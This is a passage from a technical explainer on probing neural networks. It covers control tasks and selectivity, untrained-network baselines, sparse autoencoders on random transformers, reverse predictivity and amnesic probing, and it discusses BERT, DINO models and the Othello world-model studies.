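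A smaller probe is often nearly as accurate. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, the part-of-speech probe went from over a million weights to about ten thousand. Its accuracy barely changed (97.2%), but its control score fell to 80.6%, which raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. A similar restriction on the linear probe raised its selectivity to 33.0. For heads, a penalty on large weights raised the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy by about two points. Training on fewer sentences helped with parts of speech but greatly reduced accuracy on heads. Stopping training early made little difference to part-of-speech selectivity, though it helped the hidden-layer probes for heads.

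Dropout, the most popular method at the time, switches off a random share of units at each training step. It did not make the hidden-layer probes consistently selective. With 40% dropout, the selectivity of the part-of-speech probe with one hidden layer fell from 4.5 to 4.1. But dropout raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7, well above the 7.9 it got from the setting Hewitt and Liang picked by hand. No single setting worked everywhere, and Voita and Titov count it as an advantage of description length that it does not need this kind of tuning.

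### Which layer is better?

Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their ranking. Researchers had repeatedly found that probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggested that the first layer represents them better.

| Task and probe | First layer: accuracy | Selectivity | Second layer: accuracy | Selectivity |
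|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 26.0 | 96.6 | 31.4 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 4.5 | 97.0 | 8.8 |
| Head, bilinear | 89.7 | 6.7 | 84.5 | 6.2 |
| Head, one hidden layer | 92.5 | −1.0 | 89.5 | 1.4 |

The linear part-of-speech probe's accuracy falls by 0.6 points on the real tags and 6 points on the random ones from the first layer to the second. Hewitt and Liang explain that the first layer is closer to the word embeddings, so a probe can more easily identify the word and use it as a clue to the tag. The first layer's small lead on the real tags might then come from better access to the words, not a better representation of parts of speech. They describe the second layer as more selective for every probe, but in their own figures the bilinear probe for heads is slightly less selective there, and its accuracy is 5 points lower.

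Neither accuracy nor selectivity settles which layer represents parts of speech better.

### Changing the activations instead of the labels

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* proposes a different control. A control task keeps the activations and replaces the labels, while a control function keeps the labels and strips something out of the activations. Pimentel and colleagues strip out the context. Their control function c works out which word produced the activations R, then replaces them with a fixed embedding for that word. They call the difference the gain:

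gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

T is the label, as before. The gain is the information about the label that the activations carry beyond the word's identity. To estimate it, they train the best probe they can on each version, then subtract the average surprise of the probe on the full activations from that of the other probe. By the data-processing inequality, the true gain cannot be negative, but the estimate can be if the probe on the full activations falls further short of the ideal than the other probe does.

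For parts of speech, BERT's activations gave a higher estimate than the control in only five of eleven languages. For the type of grammatical relation between two words, they gave a higher estimate in all eleven, by at most 12%. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that probing for parts of speech is not very informative, since most words are nearly always used as a single part of speech.

This affects how to read Hewitt and Liang's result, because a linear probe can have a selectivity of 26 points even if the network hasn't used context. Static word embeddings tend to put nouns near other nouns, so a probe can learn a general rule for real tags that it cannot learn for random ones. High selectivity is evidence of such a rule, while the gain is evidence about whether the network used context.

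Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that the two controls are equivalent. They also defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a network that encodes a property and a probe that learns the task, which Pimentel and colleagues had called a false dichotomy. They start from an identity:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

The loss is the probe's average surprisal, and KL is the part of it that a perfect probe of the same activations would avoid. They say the loss can be low either because the activations carry a lot of information or because KL is small, meaning the probe has learned the task.

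The identity does not support this. KL is never negative, so the loss can fall below H(T) only if the activations carry information about the label. Suppose the label has 1 bit of entropy and the activations carry no information about it. A perfect probe then has a KL of zero and a loss of 1 bit, the same as tossing a coin. In terms of information, Pimentel and colleagues are right that a probe cannot succeed by itself. Hewitt and Liang's distinction makes sense only as a question about how much computation the probe must do.

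The equivalence has a similar weakness, because Zhu and Rudzicz assume that the control labels are independent of the activations. Hewitt and Liang's labels depend on the word, which the activations reveal. If the labels were independent of the activations, no probe could have predicted 71% of the random tags in new sentences. If the activations identify every word, an ideal probe with enough data would get every random tag right, and its selectivity would be at most zero. Selectivity is positive only because real probes have limited capacity and data.

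Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the two criteria on more than 10,000 probe settings, using a multilingual version of BERT, and report that the criteria "highly agree". The rank correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high because accuracy and average surprise, computed for the same control, correlated no better (0.06 to 0.18). These results more naturally suggest that none of the measures reliably predicts how another would rank the probes.

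### Does the control score belong to the probe?

Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe itself can learn a control task, which could mean that the control score measures the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by running the same control on GPT-2, an early language model, and on a copy with random weights.

| Method | Control accuracy, trained GPT-2 | Control accuracy, random weights |
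|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 48.75% | 35.76% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 69.58% | 45.71% |
| Prompting | 74.48% | 7.66% |

The probes are the same in both columns, so the drop must come from the activations. A probe can predict a word's random tag only if it can identify the word from its activations, and GPT-2's training evidently makes that easier.

The last row is Li and colleagues' own method, prompting, which has no separate probe. They put 200 trainable "virtual tokens" in front of the sentence and let GPT-2 produce the tag as its next word. Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points, against 24.4 for the probe with hidden layers and 40.8 for the linear probe. Yet when GPT-2's weights were random, prompting did barely better on the real tags than always giving the most common one. Which method has the least capacity of its own therefore depends on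 which control we use. Li and colleagues say they don't know why prompting does so well on the trained network and so badly on the random one.

This is consistent with Hewitt and Liang's measurements, and their comparison of layers depends on control scores varying with the activations. They likened probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their materials as well as their skill. This dependence means that a control score from one network is weak evidence of how the same probe will behave on another.

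### What high selectivity rules out

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, say that high selectivity indicates that "the probe succeeds because the representation genuinely encodes the target property". This is too strong. A control score gives a rough upper limit on the accuracy a probe could reach by storing a separate label for each word. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe could reach about 71% that way, so storing labels is a poor explanation of its 97% accuracy, but the control score doesn't rule out other explanations.

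For example, suppose the two lamps are in each of 1,000 rooms, and the network carries a, b and a 20-number code for the room. We want to know whether it represents the fact that the lamps differ. A probe with two hidden units can compute the answer from a and b, and will score 100%. For the control task, we give each room a random "yes" or "no". The probe has about 50 weights, far too few to store 1,000 arbitrary answers, so it will do only a little better than chance. Its selectivity is close to 50 points, even though the network has not compared the lamps. The control task shows that the probe did not memorise the rooms, but it cannot rule out that the probe compared the lamps itself.

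Barez and colleagues themselves say that complex probes may show only that a property is computable from the activations. They recommend using probes to generate hypotheses for causal tests.

Selectivity has become something of a pass mark. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) used a probe with a hidden layer that scored 96% on parts of speech and 63% on a control task. They noted that the 33-point difference was in line with probes accepted as valid in the literature, and went on to their main experiments. But what a 33-point difference means depends on the set of tags and the network, and they used 17 tags where Hewitt and Liang used 45, on a different network. They also trained the probe on the control task for only as many steps as the real task had needed. If random tags take longer to learn, this lowers the control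 score and makes the probe look more selective.

Low selectivity is just as easy to misread. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) follows two language models through training and probes them for several properties, including the distance between a word and its head. Selectivity for this distance was negative at every stage. According to the paper, random labels were easier to learn than real ones because a word is very easy to identify from its activations, while the distance depends mostly on the rest of the sentence. The negative selectivity therefore does not mean the models lacked the information. Selectivity rose steadily during training, which suggests that the information was becoming easier to read.

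The same paper shows how subtracting the control score can make a probe look better than it is. In its tasks about short word sequences, no sequence occurred in both the training and the test data, so control probes could not rely on memorized answers, and their R² was below zero. Subtracting this negative number made selectivity higher than the probe's R² on the real task.

### What should the random labels attach to?

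A control task detects memorising only if the random labels are assigned to something that recurs in the test data. If every input is new at test time, the control score will be at chance however powerful the probe is. Barez and colleagues omit this condition when they describe the method as assigning random labels to inputs.

*Cosine Misleads* (2026) seems to have this problem. It probes models that answer multiple-choice questions about images, and its control assigns each question a random letter from A to D. Selectivity exceeded 25 points at one position in the network, and the paper concludes that the result is not an artefact of the kind of probe. But if each question appears only once in the data, no probe could predict the random letter for an unseen question, so weak and strong probes alike would score about 25% on the control.

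Such a control can still reveal mistakes, like test labels leaking into training. *Refit the Probe* (2026) moves all of each sequence's labels to a different sequence. On a task with two possible answers, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real ones scored at least 99.97%. These scores are good evidence that the experiment was set up properly, but they don't show what the probe could have memorised.

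*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea more carefully. Its probes are trained to separate successful from failed internal states, recorded at successive positions while a model writes out its reasoning. Because the same positions recur across examples, a probe could do well just by learning that some positions succeed more often. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising positions. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so that only the position's success rate is left to learn. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher on the real labels than on this second control. The gap, called selectivity, averaged 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the probes were using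 information beyond position, though this result doesn't show what that information was.

### Looking for leaked test questions

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) applies controls to the problem of checking whether a language model's training data included the questions in a benchmark. If it did, the model's score may partly reflect memory. One way to check is to train a probe to tell the suspect questions from similar ones that the model has never seen. But the probe will use any difference between the two sets. In one widely used collection, the texts the model had seen were older than those it had not, and a classifier that had no access to the model could separate them with about 86% accuracy.

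Braun therefore uses two controls. One is a random-label task, which he uses mainly to check for leaks. The other is the best classifier he can build from surface features, such as length, punctuation, short strings of letters and the words themselves. He subtracts that classifier's accuracy from the probe's and calls the difference excess separability.

A test based on excess separability also proved unreliable. Braun simulated activations with no contamination, where a sound test should raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. The false alarm rate was 3% with 96 surface features, 53% with 400, and 99% with 1,200. With more features, the control classifier was less able to find the right combination, so its accuracy fell from 65% to 57% and the probe looked better by comparison.

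His solution is to compare layers, which cancels out the surface classifier's score, and then to subtract the pattern across layers that appears when he splits the unseen questions into two groups. He tried this on a model whose makers had deliberately put test questions into its training data. One of four tests looked significant (p = 0.0075), but it was for questions included 7 times, and questions included 50 times gave no such result. When he allowed for the uncertainty in the pattern he was subtracting, p rose to 0.0745. He reports no contamination in any of his tests, even on this model. The study is small and has a single author, but it shows that a difference between two fitted scores needs its own margin of error.

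### When capacity is a problem

Capacity does not threaten an information claim that rests on properly held-out data, or a readability claim that names the probe. The doubtful step is from there to saying that the network has already worked the property out, and capacity makes that step unreliable under any of these conditions:

- The probe has few distinct examples for its size, and its score comes from data that helped to fit it. Near-copies don't count as distinct. Some of the test sets in *Steerable but Not Decodable* had about 80 items, but these were 10 inputs in 8 templates.
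- The same items occur in the training and test data, and knowing which item it is would usually be enough to predict the label. Testing on new items is the simplest remedy, where the task allows it.
- The property is a fairly simple function of other things in the activations, and the probe can compute that function. Random labels will not reveal this. It helps to find that a probe too weak to compute the function still succeeds.
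- The conclusion rests on a small difference between two layers or networks that also differ in width, or in how easily a probe can recognise the items.
- The researcher tried many layers, settings or kinds of probe and reported the best. The search is itself a way of fitting the data, and the parameter count of the winning probe does not include it.

A probe's capacity matters much less if the probe is not fitted to the kind of data it is scored on. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studies such probes. The researcher averages the activations for each of two contrasting sets of prompts, subtracts one average from the other, and applies the resulting direction unchanged to new data. No weights are fitted to the new labels, so randomising those labels reveals little. But the researcher still chooses the prompts, and a different choice can give a different direction.

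## What untrained networks and random features show

A control task randomises the labels that a probe is trained to predict. Researchers can also keep the real labels and train the same kind of probe on a copy of the network whose weights are still random. The probe's score on this copy is the untrained baseline. If the probe does no better on the trained network, training isn't what made the property readable.

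In 2018, Alexis Conneau and colleagues found that sentence encoders with random weights did surprisingly well on several probing tasks. The same year, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found that probes could predict grammatical tags very well from untrained networks, but that this effect disappeared when the probes had much less training data. A random network passes on a scrambled version of its input, and a probe needs many examples to unscramble it.

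### How random weights help a linear probe

Random weights can also make a property easier to read. No linear probe can tell whether the lamps differ from a network that stores only a and b. Add one more unit, with the arbitrary weights 2 and 1:

h = g(2a + b)

| a | b | h | 2h − 2a − b − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

The last column is ab, so a linear probe that reads a, b and h can now detect without error whether the lamps differ. Nobody trained the new unit to compare the lamps, and any two nonzero weights would have worked.

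Kutluozen and colleagues prove a general version of this, based on work by Rahimi and Recht from 2007. Let ψ(x; ω) be the response of a unit with random weights ω to an input x. Suppose we could recover a property z exactly by averaging over every possible random unit, with a suitable coefficient β(ω) for each:

z(x) = average over all ω of β(ω)ψ(x; ω)

A real layer has only d random units. A linear probe can give unit i the weight β(ωᵢ)/d, which produces

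ẑ(x) = (1/d) Σ β(ωᵢ)ψ(x; ωᵢ)

This estimates the full average from a sample of d units. Its expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K is the largest response a unit can give and R² is the average of β². If K is 1 and R is 3, this bound is 0.01 for 900 units. R tends to be small for properties that change smoothly with the input and large for those that change abruptly. For some properties no finite R exists, so the proof doesn't apply.

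This problem differs from overfitting, where a probe has so many weights that it can fit random labels. Testing on held-out data reveals overfitting but not this problem, because the estimate here is as good for new inputs as for old ones. The proof shows that good probe weights exist, but not that training will find them from a limited number of examples, which may be why Zhang and Bowman's effect depended on the amount of data. It also doesn't establish whether the layers people actually probe are wide enough.

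### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A researcher might hope to avoid the problem by doing without labels and letting the activations suggest their own features. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. It assumes that a layer can hold more features than it has units, because each feature is a direction and only a few are active at once. Given the activations h, it computes a strength for each of m features and then tries to rebuild h from them:

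s = g(Vh + c)  
ĥ = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₘdₘ + c′

V is a table of weights, c and c′ are constants, and each d is a direction in activation space. In the basic version, training adjusts all of these to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero. Typically m is dozens of times the number of units in the layer, so a sparse autoencoder is a very flexible model.

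Tens of thousands of features are too many to interpret by hand, so researchers automate the work. A language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and describes what those passages have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict which words or passages in a new set activate the feature. If the predictions are accurate, researchers count the feature as interpretable.

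Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on untrained networks. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Like most current language models, these are transformers, in which each layer combines information from different positions in the text. Heap and colleagues fitted autoencoders to the trained models, to the same models at the very start of training, and to copies with newly randomised weights. As a control, they also ran the trained models with new random noise in place of each occurrence of a word, so that two occurrences of "dog" gave the model different inputs.

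The control scored near chance. In many settings, especially with larger models, random networks scored about as well as trained ones, both on the descriptions and on how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the activations.

The features themselves suggest why. Many features in the random networks respond to a single word or word fragment, such as "papers" or "small". One responds to "Stark", as in Starkville and Tony Stark, but the language model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. The range of words that features respond to widens in later layers of the trained networks, but not of the random ones. Only the trained networks have features that respond to many different words and still match their descriptions well.

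Random weights preserve single-word features because text is already sparse. Any given word is rare, so the input is a sum of a few features out of many. If we write the input as Df, where f lists the features' strengths and D their directions, multiplying by random weights W gives (WD)f, a sum of the same few features in new directions. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that a random network can also make its input look sparser, though they don't claim to know which effect explains their main result.

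Description scores do sometimes separate trained networks from random ones. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that they did so for a one-layer transformer, and Heap and colleagues saw a wider gap in their smallest models. Checking whether features recur across random seeds may work where description scores fail. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports high scores for a GPT-2 with random weights, but the features did not recur when the autoencoder started training from a different seed. Heap and colleagues also accept that the autoencoder may have been right about the random network, which does carry the word "papers" along a direction of its own. They argue only that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found learned features, and they don't deny that autoencoders find such features in trained networks.

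Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder. When they froze every direction d at a random value, the best single feature predicted a concept such as sentiment with 70% accuracy, the same as in a fully trained autoencoder. They point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Their closest match on interpretability, 0.88 against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder, came from a milder restriction that let each direction turn by up to about 37 degrees from its random start. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the restriction leaves a lot of room for learning. With the directions frozen, one type of autoencoder accounted for 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% after normal training.

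### The linear world model

If random features can pass a test, a claim about what a network has learned needs a test that they tend to fail. Kutluozen and colleagues propose three, starting from a definition. Let z̃(x) be the factors behind an input, such as the positions of the objects in a picture, rescaled so that each has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. Write the network's activations as

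f(x) = Wz̃(x) + μ + ε(x)

where μ is a constant and ε(x) is whatever is left over, uncorrelated with the factors. The network has a linear world model of those factors, with residual level σ², if the variance of the leftover part is at most σ² times the variance of Wz̃. With σ² at 0.25, the factors account for at least 80% of the variance in the activations. The term is grander than the definition, and Kutluozen and colleagues say that they mean nothing more by it.

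**Reverse predictivity** is the score of the reversed probe, which predicts the activations from the factors:

reverse R² = 1 − (average of ‖f(x) − Wz(x) − μ‖²) / (average of ‖f(x) − f̄‖²)

Here f̄ is the average of the activations, and W and μ now take whatever values fit best. If two units carry two factors exactly and 98 others carry unrelated signals with the same variance, the R² of an ordinary linear probe, which Kutluozen and colleagues call forward R², is 1, while reverse R² is 0.02.

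Reverse R² also has a ceiling, because a linear map from 12 factors can reach at most 12 dimensions. The map can't explain more of a layer's variance than the top 12 principal components, which are the 12 perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Dividing reverse R² by the share of variance in those components makes networks easier to compare.

**Spectral concentration** measures how much of each top component is a linear function of the factors, using as many components as there are factors. The score is the average of these shares, so every component counts equally however much variance it holds.

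**Transfer** is how well an ordinary probe trained in one condition works in another, for example on pictures of the same scenes in a different style.

A low score on the first two rules out a close match to the definition. High scores don't establish one.

### A simulation with known factors

Kutluozen and colleagues tested these diagnostics on networks with one hidden layer. They passed two hidden numbers through 256 fixed cosine functions with random settings and fed the results into the networks. Some networks kept their random weights, and others learned to recover the two numbers.

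Forward R² for the random networks rose to nearly 1 by a width of about 100 units, so an ordinary probe could not distinguish wider random networks from trained ones. Reverse R² did distinguish them. It levelled off near 0.2 for the random networks, compared with 0.99 for networks trained with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 for those trained without one. The penalty probably raises reverse R² because reading a number from a faint signal takes large weights, so training with the penalty favours a strong signal.

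The other two diagnostics were less decisive. Spectral concentration in the random networks rose with width, from 0.16 at 4 units to 0.71 at 1,024, while in the trained networks it stayed close to 1. To test transfer, Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on pairs of numbers near the centre of the range and tested them on pairs further out. Probes on the widest random networks did almost as well as probes on the trained ones.

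They had expected reverse R² for random networks to fall towards zero as width increased, and they attribute the plateau to the networks' finite width. A simpler explanation is that widening a random layer adds more units of the same kind, each with about the same share of variance that is linear in the two numbers, so we shouldn't expect the overall share to fall. A linear map already explained about 25% of the variance in the cosine functions used as the network's inputs.

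### Pretrained vision models

The networks in the simulation had been trained to output the same factors the probe was meant to recover. To test a harder case, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 cartoon scenes, each with four people and two animals, and rendered every scene in both an underwater and a Western style. The factors were the 12 numbers that set the figures' positions. They probed six vision transformers, including several from the DINO family, which learn from images without labels, and ResNet-50, an older design. The table gives each pretrained network's score, followed by the score of the same design with random weights.

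| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Transfer (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
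| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.325 / 0.220 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

Every pretrained transformer does better than its random version on every measure, and the gap is much larger for reverse R² than for forward R². But the positions account for only 17% to 26% of the variance in the transformers' activations, so the activations are far from a linear world model. Larger DINOv3 models have a higher forward R² and a lower reverse R², perhaps because they also encode more information unrelated to position.

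A probe reads positions slightly better from the random version of ResNet-50 than from the trained one, and the probe's directions also transfer better between styles. Kutluozen and colleagues leave ResNet-50 out of their counts because the random version normalises its activations with default settings, when these settings would normally come from training data.

The positions are also easy to read from the images. When Kutluozen and colleagues shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels and probed the raw pixels, forward R² was 0.995, higher than for any network in the table. Reverse R² was 0.166, or 42% of its ceiling, a larger share than for any of the six transformers in the table. So the pretrained transformers' lead over random ones doesn't show that pretraining made the positions readable. More likely, pretraining preserved something that random layers partly lose.

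On other image datasets, random networks sometimes outscore pretrained ones on tests meant to show the random networks' weakness. With *3D Shapes*, simple pictures of one object against a plain background, the pretrained and random versions of the base DINOv3 model both have a forward R² of 0.96, but reverse R² is 0.11 for the pretrained version and 0.67 for the random one. The random network stays close to its input, and in such simple pictures a few factors determine most of the pixels. The result also depends on how researchers code the factors. When Kutluozen and colleagues replaced their usual coding with a plain numbered scale for every factor, the pretrained model went from 0.56 behind the random one in reverse R² to 0.08 ahead.

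The result was clearer for photographs. On 20,000 pictures of faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes each, DINOv3 and CLIP reached 28% to 36% of their ceilings, while random versions reached 7% to 11%.

### What the geometry tests miss

Reverse predictivity and spectral concentration test the geometry claim that a property accounts for most of the variation in the internal state. A network can fail both tests even if it encodes the property perfectly.

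Suppose two units encode only the time of day, as a point on a circle, like the tip of the hour hand on a 24-hour dial. We can work out the exact time from their two activations. A linear formula that predicts the activations from the hour has a reverse R² of 3/π², or about 0.30, but one that uses the sine and cosine of the time has a reverse R² of 1. The network is the same in both cases, so a low score may only mean that the researcher described the factor in the wrong way. Lee and colleagues list studies that found such curves in real models, with spirals for the numbers in addition problems and for the elements of the periodic table.

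Faint signals also score badly. In the lamp network whose product unit is ten times as strong as the others, the left lamp accounts for about 1% of the variance, so its reverse R² is about 0.01, even though the fan depends only on the left lamp.

Transfer tests whether the same readout works when irrelevant things change, which is closer to what people usually want from a representation. The scores for CLIP and ResNet-50 show that transfer tests need an untrained baseline too.

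### What beating the baseline shows

If a probe does better on a trained network than on a random one in a fair comparison, then training made the property easier for that kind of probe to read. This is stronger evidence about training than a high score alone.

Using the same penalty on large probe weights for trained and random networks can make the comparison unfair. When Kutluozen and colleagues first did this with DINOv3, the random version had a forward R² of 0.33. Its activations vary much less, so a probe needs larger weights to read them, and the fixed penalty held those weights down. Tuning the penalty separately for each network doubled the random version's score to 0.66. Results also depend on how the weights are randomized. Heap and colleagues found that weights redrawn to match the mean and spread of the trained weights gave results closer to the trained network's than those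 from its actual starting weights. Probing the raw input is also useful because, as the cartoon scenes show, a probe can do worse on a random network's activations than on the data that went into it.

Even if a property is easier to decode from a trained network than from an untrained one, the trained network may not use it. Training may make the property easier to decode as a side effect, for example by preserving more of the input. Even intervention tests need an untrained baseline, because random networks can pass some of them.

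A network that fails to beat the baseline may still use the property. Suppose the lamp network starts with one unit for each lamp and random output weights, and training changes only those output weights until the fan follows the left lamp. A probe on the two lamp units reads the left lamp perfectly before and after training, so the trained network doesn't beat its baseline, even though training made the fan depend on the left lamp alone.

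## Does the network use what the probe finds?

A probe can find a property that the network doesn't need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tried to create such networks using natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained one network only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help it choose between answers. They trained a second network on a sample of the same size with mixed tenses. They then froze both networks and trained probes to predict the tense of new sentences.

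For one design, the probes were right 82.8% of the time on the past-tense network and 82.9% on the other. Guessing would give 50%. Similarly, probes for whether the subject was singular or plural scored 78.8% on a network that had seen only singular subjects and 79.5% on its counterpart.

Much of this information came from the pretrained GloVe word embeddings that Ravichander and colleagues used. When the networks had to learn their own embeddings, probing accuracy on tense fell to around 63%, and it was still almost the same whether or not the training sentences had varied in tense. In another experiment, they trained networks to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. Probes could detect the "c" well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the answer. They detected it less well in smaller networks, which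 suggests that a network with spare capacity passes irrelevant information along.

These experiments show that a probe can score highly on a property the task doesn't need. They don't show that the mixed-tense networks ignored tense, because nobody intervened on those networks. Keeping tense constant also doesn't push a network to discard it, so a network trained on data where tense was misleading might behave differently. Belinkov cites a more encouraging result. Lovering and colleagues found that when a property was easier to extract, as measured by description length, a network's predictions tended to be more consistent with it.

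### Removing a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the information a probe finds by removing that information. They trained a linear probe on BERT's last layer, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this with new probes until a new one did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. BERT normally gets 94% of words right in this setting because its input includes the word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

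| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Kind of named thing | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

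Probes found phrase boundaries fairly well, given that always guessing the most common label would score only 59%. But removing the boundary information improved BERT's performance very slightly. We can learn much less from the first row, because BERT's layer has 768 units, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions did almost as much damage.

Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the effect of removing it (rank correlation 0.085, p = 0.871), and concluded that probing performance does not indicate importance. Six properties are too few to support this conclusion, because a rank correlation across six points has to reach almost 0.9 to be significant by the usual test. The result also depends on how we measure importance. If we subtract the harm done by removing random directions, the correlation rises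 to about 0.6, which isn't significant either. Their results do support the narrower claim that a probe can find a property the network doesn't use.

Even that claim depends on whether BERT can see the word. Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the word hidden, so that BERT had to infer it from the context, and accuracy with nothing removed fell to 57.7%. Removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for random removal. The effect is small, but this time it is in the direction we would expect if BERT used phrase boundaries.

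The hidden-word experiments also gave the best evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. Removing the 12 tags cut BERT's accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "final" instead of "a". We would not expect BERT to put verbs and adjectives where small grammatical words belong if the removal had simply damaged the layer.

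When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from earlier layers instead, the damage was greatest around layer 3 and at layer 12. But when the word was hidden, probes could read parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers. So the layer where a property is easiest to read isn't necessarily the one where it matters most. Later layers could also rebuild some of the missing information. When the word was visible, removal from any of the first seven layers lowered the scores of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points. Some information about parts of speech must have survived the removal, which deletes only what a linear probe can find.

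### The board inside an Othello network

Othello is a game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on an 8-by-8 board. When a player encloses a line of the opponent's stones between two of their own, those stones flip to the player's colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million random games, each written as a list of the squares played. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, but its top prediction was a legal move 99.99% of the time. Leaving a quarter of all possible games out of the training data barely changed this accuracy, so the network had not simply memorised games.

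Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, compared with 27–29% on an untrained copy of the network. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with at least 25% on the untrained copy. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board and that the representation seemed to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

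*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the worry that a nonlinear probe may have computed the board itself. The untrained baseline partly answers this, because the same kind of probe couldn't compute the board from random features. Li and colleagues answered it further with an intervention. They picked a square and, from the fourth layer onwards, adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output showed a different stone there. If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce.

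Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled each stone as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. This change raised the accuracy of linear probes from at most 75% to 99.6%.

A disc's colour is the XOR of whether the current player owns it and whose turn it is, so a linear probe cannot compute colour from those two features. It can still detect which squares are empty. On average 53% of them are, so a probe that identifies every empty square and guesses at random for the rest will be right 0.53 + 0.47/2 = 76.5% of the time, which is roughly the accuracy that the linear probes for colour achieved.

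The worry about the nonlinear probe was therefore partly justified, since the probe computed one XOR for each square. But the network had already done the hard part, which is working out who owns each stone after dozens of moves and flips.

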